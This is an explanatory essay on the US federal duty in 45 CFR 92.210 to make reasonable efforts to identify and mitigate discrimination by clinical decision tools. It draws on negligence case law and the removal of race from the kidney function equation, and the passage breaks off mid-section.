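# What "reasonable efforts" should mean in duties to audit AI decision tools

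## The federal duty and the tools it covers

Some laws require organisations that use AI and other decision tools to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce the harm these tools can do, without defining how much effort is enough. The main example in the United States is 45 CFR 92.210, a 2024 federal rule on discrimination by tools used in patient care. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule, and the department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces it.

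Suppose a hospital buys a risk model to pick patients for a care management programme, in which nurses closely monitor people with complicated illnesses. The model does not use race, and the vendor reports good overall accuracy. But the vendor trained it to predict how much each patient will cost, on the theory that sicker people cost more. American health care has long spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were just as ill, so the model scores Black patients too low and too few of them get a nurse. *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* (La Cava, Cohen and Aysola, 2025) cites a very similar real case, in which a widely used algorithm excluded race but was still significantly biased because the outcome it predicted was correlated with race. If a patient complained, the hospital might truthfully answer that it did not know about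 the bias. OCR would then have to decide whether the hospital had tried hard enough to find out.

### Whom the rule binds

The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Congress took these grounds from four older statutes: Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for race, colour and national origin; Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972 for sex; the Age Discrimination Act of 1975; and section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 for disability. Each statute came with its own case law. As La Cava and colleagues point out, this makes it hard to win a claim of discrimination based on a combination of traits (against older Black women, say), even though the 2024 regulation forbids that too.

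The regulation applies to "covered entities", which the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations) defines in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) as HHS itself, the insurance exchanges created by the Affordable Care Act, and every recipient of federal financial assistance from HHS. Most are recipients, which include hospitals, clinics, physicians' practices, pharmacies, nursing facilities, health insurers and state Medicaid programmes. The assistance can be a grant, loan, subsidy or contract of insurance, received directly or indirectly. If an organisation's main business is health care or health coverage, the regulation covers all of its operations.

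A company that builds and sells a tool is a covered entity only if it meets the same test. So in the case above, the regulation binds the hospital but quite possibly not the vendor, who knows far more about the model.

### What counts as a tool

The regulation applies to "patient care decision support tools" ("tools"). A tool is any automated or non-automated method or technology that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making in its health programmes. The definition places almost no limit on the type of method or technology, so whether something counts as a tool depends on who uses it and for what purpose.

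The duty covers paper tools as well as software. In the preamble to the final rule, which HHS published in the Federal Register (2024), OCR's example of a non-automated tool is a Crisis Standards of Care flowchart, which guides who gets treated first when an emergency leaves too few resources for everyone. Such a flowchart can discriminate if it screens out disabled patients based on guesses about how they would respond to life-saving care, without an individual assessment. The duty also covers formulas, and the preamble's recurring example is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and used to give a different result for Black patients. Calculators, software inside medical devices, and AI models are covered too, whether the models advise a clinician or act on their own.

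The duty also covers insurers' software. Insurers often require prior authorisation, or advance approval, before paying for a treatment, and many use software to decide whether the treatment is medically necessary. OCR counts these programs as tools because they directly affect the care that patients receive on their doctors' orders. It cites press reports about a program that private Medicare plans used to deny rehabilitation claims without considering the patients' individual circumstances.

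OCR excluded tools used for billing and administration, automated medical coding, fraud detection, patient scheduling, facilities management, inventory, supply chains, investments and staffing, but only when these uses are "unrelated to clinical decision-making affecting patient care". Coverage therefore depends on how a covered entity uses a program, not what kind of program it is. This distinction is not very secure, because a scheduling program that double-books patients predicted to miss their appointments would presumably be excluded, even though the patients who do turn up get shorter visits. OCR knew of research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed and inadequate care for poorer patients, and it asked for comments on whether to widen the rule. The National Health Law Program also noted in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that many tools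 used in health care fall outside the definition.

### One ban and two duties of effort

Section 92.210 has three paragraphs. Under paragraph (a), a covered entity "must not discriminate" on any of the six grounds through its use of tools.

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, and La Cava and colleagues define it as intentional. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another, and a claimant need not prove intent. La Cava and colleagues expect most lawsuits over decision tools to be of the disparate-impact kind. Disparate impact usually arises through a proxy, a variable that is correlated with a protected trait and can stand in for it. The classic case is redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve mostly Black districts,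 using geography as a proxy for race. The hospital's model picked up the racial pattern from past spending, without anyone needing to intend it.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a tool's errors amount to discrimination. La Cava and colleagues simulate a model for two groups of patients, where the outcome occurs in 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. If the designer sets the thresholds so that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, the model misses a larger share of the true cases in the first group and raises more false alarms in the second. If the designer equalises those error rates instead, a flag becomes less likely to be correct in the first group. More data does not remove this conflict, and paragraph (a) contains no guidance on which inequality counts as discrimination.

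Paragraph (b) gives covered entities "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" their uses of tools that "employ input variables or factors that measure" any of the six traits. An input variable is a piece of information a tool uses to produce its result. Because the duty is ongoing, checking a tool only at purchase does not fulfill it.

Paragraph (b) is quite modest in one respect, because it concerns a tool's inputs, and a hospital could in principle meet it by reading a list of inputs for every tool it uses. That falls well short of an audit, which is a structured check of how a tool behaves, including whether its errors differ between groups. La Cava and colleagues describe the rule as requiring regular audits of tools with protected inputs, but the word "audit" does not appear in section 92.210.

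Paragraph (c) requires a covered entity to make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from the use of each tool it has identified under (b). Mitigation can be any step that lowers the risk, from retraining staff to withdrawing the tool, and audits are one option. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), an open letter from HHS's OCR dated January 2025, lists audits of tools in "real world" scenarios among the measures that covered entities might take.

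The ban in (a) concerns a result, while the duties in (b) and (c) concern conduct. A hospital that never examines its tools violates (b) even if all of them are harmless. A hospital that examines its tools carefully and responds sensibly may still use one that discriminates, in which case it meets (b) and (c) but may still violate (a).

OCR wrote in the Federal Register preamble that Section 1557 also forbids discrimination by proxy as a general principle. But it excused covered entities from having to identify every tool that measures a protected trait indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures. It told them only to "exercise caution" with tools known to use such measures. La Cava and colleagues think this misdirects effort. Many of the best-known biased tools, including the one in the opening case, had no protected trait among the inputs that caused the bias. They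 also worry that developers will drop protected traits from their models just to spare customers the duty, even where a model with the trait would be more accurate or fairer.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because most medical risk models use age, which is a protected trait. If the hospital's model does, paragraph (b) applies to it, and paragraph (c) then covers "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", which is not limited to age discrimination. On that reading, the hospital must also make some effort to address race discrimination. OCR's comments in the preamble only partly support this reading. They allow mitigation to vary with the input variable, and suggest that for age it may be enough to show a sound clinical reason for including it.

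OCR's examples also go beyond the wording of paragraph (b). The HHS letter lists the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen from light passed through a finger, as a tool that may call for mitigation because it can read too high in patients with darker skin. But race is not an input to the device. OCR either reads paragraph (b) more broadly than its text or had the general ban in mind and did not separate the two.

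### How the wording came about

The original proposal, which HHS published on 4 August 2022, did not include the two duties of effort. Its provision on algorithms only prohibited a covered entity from discriminating through the use of "clinical algorithms" in its decision-making. HHS asked whether it should name AI explicitly, and whether it should explain what covered entities must do to find and reduce discrimination.

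In the replies, which OCR summarises in the Federal Register, some commenters wanted the scope limited to flowcharts and clinical algorithms, with AI excluded, while others wanted it to include every automated system in health care. OCR replaced "clinical algorithm" with the current term and confirmed that AI is covered.

Some commenters objected that health care providers do not design most of the algorithms they use and know little about how they work. They said it was infeasible to audit every algorithm and impracticable to make providers police their own supply chains. One proposed holding physicians liable only if a reasonable physician knew, or should have known, that the algorithm's inputs and logic were likely to discriminate. Other commenters instead asked for a list of required measures, including written policies, staff training, warnings to patients about suspect algorithms, assessments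 from developers and annual reports to OCR.

OCR gave each side part of what it wanted. It added paragraphs (b) and (c), which require covered entities to look for tools that risk discriminating and to reduce that risk. But it required only "reasonable efforts" for both duties and did not mandate any particular step. It agreed that many of the proposed measures would be good practice, accepted that nobody can always remove bias completely, and concluded that a reasonable-efforts standard "strikes the right balance" between the need to reduce discrimination and the burden on covered entities. The 2025 letter took the same approach, listing many steps that covered entities may take but requiring none of them.

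Commenters also asked for a duty to tell patients which tools a covered entity uses and what data went into them. OCR refused, partly because tools change often and notices cost money, and partly because developers may not share the information with their customers. OCR was somewhat reassured by a separate HHS rule that requires developers of certified health software to disclose such details to users, but Healthcare Dive reports that HHS has proposed dropping that requirement for AI tools.

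The last dispute was over who should be liable when a tool discriminates. Many commenters wanted developers to share the liability. One wanted manufacturers, instead of users, to face strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. Another asked for a safe harbour that would protect covered entities that use a tool as its maker intended. OCR did not create the safe harbour, and answered that each covered entity is responsible for its own compliance, whatever obligations a developer may have. It also declined "to impose strict liability on covered entities", which is hard to reconcile with paragraph (a), because that paragraph makes no allowance for effort. In the same reply, OCR insisted that covered entities must ensure that their use of a tool does not result in discrimination. It is still unclear how the ban would apply to a careful hospital with a discriminatory tool.

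HHS published the final rule on 6 May 2024, and the ban took effect on 5 July 2024. OCR accepted that covered entities needed time to prepare for the two new duties, so it gave them another 300 days, until 1 May 2025.

Litigation over the wider regulation has not affected section 92.210. On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the regulation, but only insofar as they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In its notice of the judgment in the Federal Register (2026), HHS does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions and confirms that the other provisions remain in force. The eCFR text of 16 July 2026 still contains all three of the section's paragraphs. Related law is less settled, since HHS (2026) announced a week later that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its separate Title VI regulations.

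The hospital with the risk model already has a duty to make reasonable efforts, but nobody has defined which efforts are reasonable. OCR has promised to judge each case on its facts, including the organisation's size and what the developer disclosed. It may be enough for the hospital to ask the vendor for a list of inputs and file the answer. Or the hospital may have to run the model on its own patients' records, compare the errors by race, and stop using the model if they differ, which would take far more work.

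## What negligence law means by reasonable care

The hospital with the risk model has to decide how much care to take. Courts have long judged such decisions under negligence law, which lets people sue for harm caused by someone else's carelessness. Negligence law requires people and organisations to take "reasonable care" to avoid harming others. Lawyers use "standard of care" for what that requires in a given profession and situation. OCR did not write negligence law into section 92.210, so these court decisions do not settle what the section means. They are useful because OCR left open how much care is reasonable, and judges have had to answer that question in cases about real accidents.

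### The four elements

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The defendant owed her a duty of care, the defendant breached it by taking less than reasonable care, the breach caused her harm, and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. A hospital will rarely deny that it owes its patients a duty. Breach is more contentious, and MDDUS, in *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*, calls it "the first major hurdle" in any case. (MDDUS is a British organisation that defends doctors.)

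A claimant can prove a breach of duty and still lose on causation. In January 1984 Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old with croup, was in a London hospital when he twice turned white and struggled to breathe. The nurses called for a doctor each time, but none came. Half an hour after the second attack, his airway blocked and his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that the senior doctor, Dr Horn, had breached her duty, but the claim failed on causation.

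As Jones explains in *Case analysis* (2002), a claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. A tube in the boy's windpipe would have prevented the cardiac arrest, but Horn, who did not come, testified that she would not have inserted one even if she had, and the trial judge believed her. The boy's mother could then win only by proving that leaving the tube out would itself have been negligent, which she failed to do.

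Causation would be at least as hard to prove against the hospital with the risk model. A patient who did not get a nurse would have to show that a proper check would have exposed the bias, that the hospital would then have changed or dropped the model, that a fairer model would have picked her, and that a nurse would have kept her well. If she fails to prove any of these, she loses, however careless the hospital was. But courts work out how much care is enough when they consider breach, not causation.

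### Weighing the precaution against the harm

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her ropes badly, the barges drifted off, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce the damages it could recover.

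Judge Learned Hand went through a century of rulings on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because what an owner must do depends on three quantities that vary with place and time: the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if

$$B < P \times L$$

Hand weighed the three factors without putting numbers on them. He pointed to the crowded wartime harbour, the short January days and the constant shifting of barges, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. He treated the burden as including the bargee's loss of freedom as well as money, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

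An invented example shows how the test would apply to an audit. A hospital uses a tool that has a 25% chance of containing a flaw that would harm 20 patients this year, at a loss of $15,000 each. Without an audit, the expected loss is 25% of $300,000, or $75,000. An audit costs $40,000 a year and would catch the flaw 80% of the time. The test compares that cost with the expected loss the audit would prevent, which is 80% of $75,000, or $60,000. The audit would prevent more loss than it costs, so skipping it is careless. A clinic with a tenth of the patients would pay the same for the audit but prevent only $6,000 of expected loss, so skipping it is not careless.

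The clinic still has some responsibility, though. Suppose a basic check is also available that costs $2,000 and catches the flaw 40% of the time.

| Invented example | Hospital | Clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients harmed if the tool is flawed | 20 | 2 |
| Expected loss with no check | $75,000 | $7,500 |
| Loss prevented by the $40,000 audit | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Loss prevented by the $2,000 check | $30,000 | $3,000 |

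The clinic should run the basic check. The hospital's position also changes, because if it already runs the basic check, replacing it with the full audit prevents another $30,000 of loss but costs another $38,000. The hospital can therefore reasonably stay with the basic check. The test compares levels of effort, so a claimant does better to name a specific extra step that was worth its cost than to argue that the hospital should have done more.

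The answer also depends heavily on a guess about how likely a flaw is. If the chance is 15% instead of 25%, the full audit prevents only $36,000 in expected harm and is no longer worth $40,000, even for a hospital that does nothing else. A hospital that has never examined its tools may sincerely believe the lower figure. Negligence law deals with this partly through notice, meaning information from which an organisation knew or should have known of a risk. Published evidence that similar tools are biased raises the probability of a flaw that a careful hospital would assume.

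The test leaves out who bears the loss. The hospital pays for the audit and the patients suffer the harm, but a dollar counts the same on either side. The sum is also the same whether the 20 patients are a random mix or all Black, although that is the main consideration for a rule about discrimination. Some harms have no obvious price, such as when a patient is passed over because of her race but her health does not suffer. Putting a price on the other harms can reintroduce bias. If L is the patients' lost earnings or medical bills, harm to poorer patients counts for less. This resembles the mistake in the hospital's model, which used spending as a measure of need.

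Hand offered the algebra tentatively, saying that it "possibly" brings the idea into relief. English courts weigh similar factors and add the social usefulness of what the defendant was doing. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, describes this approach as "not a formula, but a framework for reasoned judgment". That seems the right way to use Hand's test too, because the numbers are usually rough estimates.

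### When a whole trade skips the precaution

Most people follow the usual practice of their trade or profession, which lawyers call its custom, instead of doing this calculation. A defendant's most natural answer to a charge of carelessness is that everyone else in the trade behaves the same way.

Hand had already dealt with that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The crews of other tows on the same coast had heard a weather report and taken shelter. The crews of the two tugs missed the evening forecast of strong winds because the tugs' owner had not supplied radios and their own sets were not working. In the excerpt of the opinion in Whitney's *Case brief*, Hand noted that an adequate radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. Only one towing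 line equipped its tugs with radios.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and "courts must in the end say what is required". That language is broader than the case needed, because Hand also observed that there was "no custom at all" about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. When some operators think a device necessary, he reasoned, a court can say that they were right and the others too slack. If some hospitals already test their risk models for racial differences, the hospitals that do not are in much the same position as the tugs without radios.

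As Nikolic explains in *Regarded as Competent* (2026), American courts treated medicine differently for much of the twentieth century. They measured doctors against what doctors in good standing ordinarily did, so the profession set its own legal standard just by practising. The usual justification is that jurors cannot evaluate medical methods from scratch. Berz adds that relying on custom makes fact-finding easier and verdicts more predictable. The drawback is that doctors take a legal risk if they replace an outdated customary method with a better one.

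The Supreme Court of Washington's *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the famous exception. Barbara Helling saw the same eye doctors for years about irritation that they attributed to her contact lenses. By the time they measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32, glaucoma had destroyed nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts on both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The doctors had followed that practice, and they won at trial and on the first appeal.

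The state supreme court reversed. It quoted Hand on lagging trades and reasoned that the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless, while the blindness it could prevent was severe and permanent. The court ruled as a matter of law that the doctors had been negligent, without sending the question back to a jury. Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about the reasoning. He thought calling the doctors careless attached an undeserved moral stigma to them, since they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. In his view, the court was close to imposing strict liability because the doctors could bear the loss better than the patient could.

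The court invoked Hand but did not do his calculation. Suppose blindness counts as a loss of $1 million (an invented figure). At one case in 25,000, the expected loss is $40 per patient, so a perfect test would be worth giving if its total cost were less than $40. But the US Preventive Services Task Force (1996) reported a survey in which a common pressure threshold caught only 44% of glaucoma cases and wrongly flagged 8% of people without the disease. If those figures held for younger adults, the test would be worth less than $18 per patient, and screening 25,000 of them would produce about 2,000 false alarms while probably missing the one real case. The judges had written that there was "no doubt" the test would detect the disease. They may have imposed a precaution that was not worth taking, which is the danger that deference to custom was meant to avoid.

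Even so, *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (1983) found an increase in pressure tests on patients under 40 at two optometry centres in Pennsylvania and Maryland, and its abstract cites literature indicating a nationwide change. The timing fits the ruling but does not by itself show that the ruling caused the change.

Washington's legislature tried to undo *Helling* in 1975 with a statute that required claimants to show that a doctor fell short of the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), a majority of the state's Supreme Court held that *Helling* survived. The original bill had said "practiced" instead of "possessed", and the majority reasoned that eye doctors possessed the skill to do more tests whether or not they usually did them. Two dissenters pointed out, fairly convincingly, that the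 committee's report had named *Helling* as the reason for the bill.

Elisabeth Gates had a stronger case than Helling. She was 54 and very short-sighted, which doubled her risk, and her first pressure reading was borderline. Two further tests were available, both cheap and safe, but the clinic used neither over two years and a dozen visits while her sight failed. The court ordered a new trial, with an instruction that jurors consider a test's cost, difficulty, reliability and risk to the patient. It also described a "red flag" that makes further testing necessary. A duty to investigate a warning sign is much easier to defend than a duty to screen everyone, and it applies well to a hospital that has seen odd results from one of its tools.

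### The English cases

English courts initially deferred more to professional practice and have kept most of that deference. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was seriously injured during electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant, and nobody had held him down. MDDUS, in *A responsible body of medical men*, recounts that the patient's own expert called the lack of restraint "foolhardy", while other psychiatrists supported the doctor. Some believed that restraint made fractures more likely. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if others disagree.

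Patrick Bolitho's case tested how far this went. Five experts testified that any competent doctor would have inserted a tube after the second attack, but the hospital's three experts testified that the boy's symptoms did not call for one. The trial judge had doubts about the hospital's experts, since a tube was the safe choice with a child who might stop breathing, but he thought he could not substitute his own view for theirs.

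In 1997 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld his decision but changed the reasoning. Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that a court must be satisfied that the expert opinion has "a logical basis". In particular, the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He added that a judge would very seldom be right to find a competent expert's view unreasonable. The three experts met this standard, partly because inserting a tube meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, which has its own dangers. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) sharply criticises this outcome. It argues that trial judges choose between conflicting witnesses in every other kind of case, and that five experts had given the judge a sound medical reason for the view he was inclined to take.

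Some defendants do fail the logic requirement. In *Hucks v Cole* (Court of Appeal, 1968), a doctor did not give penicillin to a patient with septic spots on her skin, although he knew the bacteria in them could cause blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same. The court still found negligence, and one judge stressed that courts should closely examine a gap in professional practice when the risk "can be easily and inexpensively avoided". *Bradfield-Kay v Cope* (2020), a note from the Water Incident Research Hub (WIRH), describes a more recent case about a hip replacement. The surgeon had placed a component where it could interfere with a tendon, as other surgeons did. The judge found no logical basis for running a well-known risk that the surgeon could have avoided.

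Under this approach, a hospital could not defend itself just by showing that other hospitals do not check their tools for bias. It would need evidence that competent people had weighed the risk against the cost of checking and had a sensible reason not to check.

### The 2024 restatement

American law has moved partly in the same direction. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, announced in *Torts* (2024) that its members had approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024. Restatements summarize the law, and courts often follow them but do not have to. New York's highest court, for example, has called customary practice the "touchstone" of malpractice analysis, and the restatement does not change that by itself.

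Section 5 requires the level of skill and care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable circumstances. Customary practice is evidence of that standard but no longer defines it. As Nikolic explains, the difference matters when what doctors usually do differs from what they judge to be competent care. If most doctors take a shortcut that they themselves regard as poor care, they cannot defend it by showing that it is common. A doctor who tries something new that colleagues consider reasonable is not negligent merely because it is unusual.

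Commentators disagree about how much power this gives juries. Aaron and colleagues (2025) write in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* that juries can sometimes override customary practices that fall short of contemporary standards. Hall (2025), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, stresses that Hand's principle about lagging trades does not fully apply to professionals. Hall quotes the institute's commentary on professional liability, under which, if professionals agree on how to meet the standard of care, "the jury may not second-guess that determination". The two accounts are compatible if "contemporary standards" means the profession's own, because a jury could then reject a customary practice unless doctors agree that it is competent.

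The restatement also contains an illustration that closely resembles *Helling*, with the opposite result. A patient argues from common sense that a cheap test would have been worth giving, brings no expert, and loses. So a claimant who relied only on Hand's arithmetic would usually fail in a medical case. She would need a qualified expert to testify that competent providers would have taken the precaution. (Guidelines from medical societies can also serve as evidence, with more weight for a doctor who followed one than against a doctor who did not.)

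Nikolic's main criticism concerns practices that a respectable minority of doctors still accepts despite good evidence against them. In one of the restatement's examples, a surgeon uses an old tourniquet technique, and the patient's expert testifies that it damages nerves. The surgeon is not negligent if a respectable minority still uses the technique, but is negligent if experts testify that the profession no longer regards it as acceptable. Neither version of the example gives the strength of the evidence of nerve damage. Nikolic would also require that professional acceptance be justifiable in light of the evidence.

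The gap matters for biased tools because researchers can show that a formula misjudges one group of patients years before clinicians stop regarding its use as competent practice. During those years, it is unclear under the restatement whether a doctor who keeps using the formula is negligent.

### The hospital's own duty, and safety rules

Most of these cases concern an individual doctor's judgement, but a hospital also owes patients a duty of its own. The leading American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 1965. A college football player broke his leg, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a cast that cut off the circulation. His toes swelled and darkened, and surgeons elsewhere eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The hospital argued that only doctors practise medicine, so it should not answer for their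 decisions. The court upheld a verdict against the hospital because jurors could reasonably find that its nurses had not checked the circulation often enough and that it should have required a consultation with a specialist.

Jones, who is an anaesthetist as well as a barrister, makes a similar point about Patrick Bolitho. The lawyers spent over a decade on whether one doctor would have inserted a tube. Jones argues that a better question was whether the hospital had a safe system for a child whose airway might close. A duty to have a safe system suits decision tools well, because the organisation usually picks the software and the doctor just sees the score.

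These cases do not settle whether choosing and checking software is a professional medical judgement or ordinary management, like equipping a tug. If it is a medical judgement, a court following the restatement would ask what similar providers regard as competent. If it is management, Hand's approach applies and a jury can find that every hospital has taken too little care. Griffin (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care*, lists negligence by the owner of an AI system separately from medical malpractice. Checking a tool seems to involve both, because it takes clinical expertise to decide which error rates matter to patients, but not to decide that someone should look at them.

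In *Darling* the jury also heard about state licensing regulations, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws. The court treated them as evidence of what the hospital should have done, which the jury could accept or reject. A safety rule sometimes has a stronger effect. Under negligence per se, breaking the rule counts as carelessness in itself, and the claimant does not have to argue about what a reasonable person would have done. The rule must aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the claimant. In the classic case, *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence, unless the driver had an excuse. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

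Negligence per se would do little to help a patient harmed by a biased tool enforce the duties in section 92.210 to make "reasonable efforts". The doctrine is useful when a rule is specific, because a court can easily tell whether, for example, a buggy had its lights on. To find that a hospital had failed to make "reasonable efforts", a court would first have to decide which efforts were reasonable, which is the question the doctrine is meant to avoid.

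### Reasonable care and reasonable efforts

Reasonable care and reasonable efforts are both standards of conduct that vary with the circumstances, and neither guarantees a good result. An early example of the resemblance appears in *The T. J. Hooper*, in a part of the opinion unrelated to radios. The contracts for carrying the coal excused the barge owners if they had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. The barges leaked in the gale and their pumps failed. Hand accepted that a storm can find weak spots "which no diligence can discover", so a leak alone did not prove a lack of effort. But he called the owners' examination of the pumps "perfunctory" and rejected the excuse. A hospital that files a vendor's list of inputs without reading it is open to the same criticism.

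The main difference from negligence is that a hospital can breach a duty of reasonable efforts without injuring anyone. Negligence law compensates people for harm, so a claim requires both damage and proof that the breach caused it. Under paragraphs (b) and (c) of section 92.210, OCR needs to show neither. If an effort-based rule had covered Patrick Bolitho's ward, the failure to send a doctor would have been a violation on its own, and eight experts would not have had to debate what the doctor would have done on arrival. For decision tools, this removes the hardest part of the case, proving causation, because a patient can seldom trace her illness to a score.

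A negligence trial comes after an injury, when hindsight can make the missing precaution look obvious, as it perhaps did in *Helling*. A regulator can review a hospital's efforts before anyone knows whether the tool is harmful, and has to judge them by what the hospital could have known.

Cost is relevant to both standards, since OCR chose its wording partly to limit the burden on covered entities, which allows something like Hand's test. Custom should matter less, because if the usual practice of providers who know little about their algorithms defined reasonable efforts, the rule would require very little of them.

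### Whether the standard suits statistical machines

One objection to borrowing from negligence law is that its standard describes a reasonable person, and statistical software does not go wrong the way people do. A person can foresee that an unattended barge might sink, but nobody can foresee which patient a model will misjudge, and often nobody can explain the error afterwards. Berz mentions spurious correlations and inscrutable statistical pathways as reasons to doubt that clinicians can be expected to question a model's recommendations and take responsibility for them.

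This is a good argument against blaming a doctor for a single bad score, but a much weaker one against blaming a hospital that never checked the model. The standard applies to the people and organisations that choose and use the software. Hand's test was about probabilities, so the owner of the *Anna C* did not need to know which barge would break loose or when. Software is in one respect easier to judge than a harbour, because a hospital with enough patients and decent records can measure how often a model errs and for whom. English courts do not hold defendants liable for risks that were unknown at the time, but the risk of bias in health care algorithms has been public for years.

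Froomkin and colleagues, whom Berz quotes, predict that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some areas of medicine once they are demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz disagrees, arguing that a duty to use or follow an AI tool arises only when an institution has validated it and clinicians have enough information to judge when it applies. Much of the burden of justification then shifts from the doctor to the bodies that design, approve and endorse the tool. Berz adds that courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to keep or disclose information it controls. A hospital that endorses a risk model for its staff bears part of the burden of justifying it, so Berz's argument supports a duty to check the model before relying on it.

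A tool can reduce errors overall and still make one group worse off. Suppose doctors working alone miss 100 serious cases a year in each of two equally large groups of patients, while a model would miss 40 in the first group and 120 in the second. The total would fall from 200 to 160, so under Hand's test, if every missed case counts equally, adopting the model is reasonable and refusing it might even be careless. But the model would miss 20 more cases in the second group than the doctors do. A hospital that uses cost-benefit reasoning to decide what section 92.210 requires therefore has to work out the expected harm for each group separately, because discrimination can get worse even when the total improves.

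## How race was removed from the kidney function equation

Unlike negligence cases, which usually concern one defendant's response to one risk, the kidney function equation involved a whole profession changing its mind about a tool. For about two decades, American laboratories used a formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. Hospitals, medical societies and the national transplant network gave up the formula between 2017 and 2023, and OCR later used the case as its fullest example of what reasonable efforts require.

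The formula is a clinical score, which turns patient data into a number used in diagnosis, treatment or allocation. It contained a race adjustment, a term that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race.

### What the score measures and what depends on it

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter out of the blood each minute. In a healthy young adult it is around 100 millilitres. Measuring it directly takes hours, because a clinic has to inject a substance and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. Laboratories therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter badly. The result is called the estimated GFR, or eGFR, and a low number means poor kidney function.

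Doctors use eGFR to diagnose chronic kidney disease, grade its severity, choose drug doses and decide when to refer someone to a kidney specialist. The disease affects more than one in seven American adults (Cusick, Chertow and colleagues, 2024, *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms*). In most of these decisions, eGFR is one consideration among several.

The transplant waiting list follows a more mechanical rule. For adults, according to the rule quoted in the court opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (FindLaw), waiting time starts on the earliest of three dates: the day the patient registers, if kidney function is already 20 or lower; the day it later falls to 20; or the day regular dialysis begins. Each day of waiting adds 1/365 of a point to the patient's score, and waiting time is the main factor in deciding who is offered a compatible kidney.

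A patient whose eGFR stays above 20 can still begin accruing waiting time for a transplant by starting dialysis. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, explains that an inflated eGFR therefore deprives him of the waiting time that other patients accrue before dialysis.

### The two equations

The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group known as CKD-EPI, published an equation in 2009 that became one of the two most widely used. With S for creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), it is

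$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa},1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}]$$

where κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The min and max terms let creatinine count differently above and below κ. Only one of them matters for any given patient, because the other equals 1.

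The last factor raises a Black patient's result by 15.9%. Researchers derived it by fitting the formula to data from earlier studies that had measured participants' GFR directly. In those data, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, so the best-fitting formula scaled their estimates up. Researchers had attributed the difference to greater muscle mass, an explanation that HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* calls a misconception and a stereotype.

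The 2021 CKD-EPI equation leaves race out:

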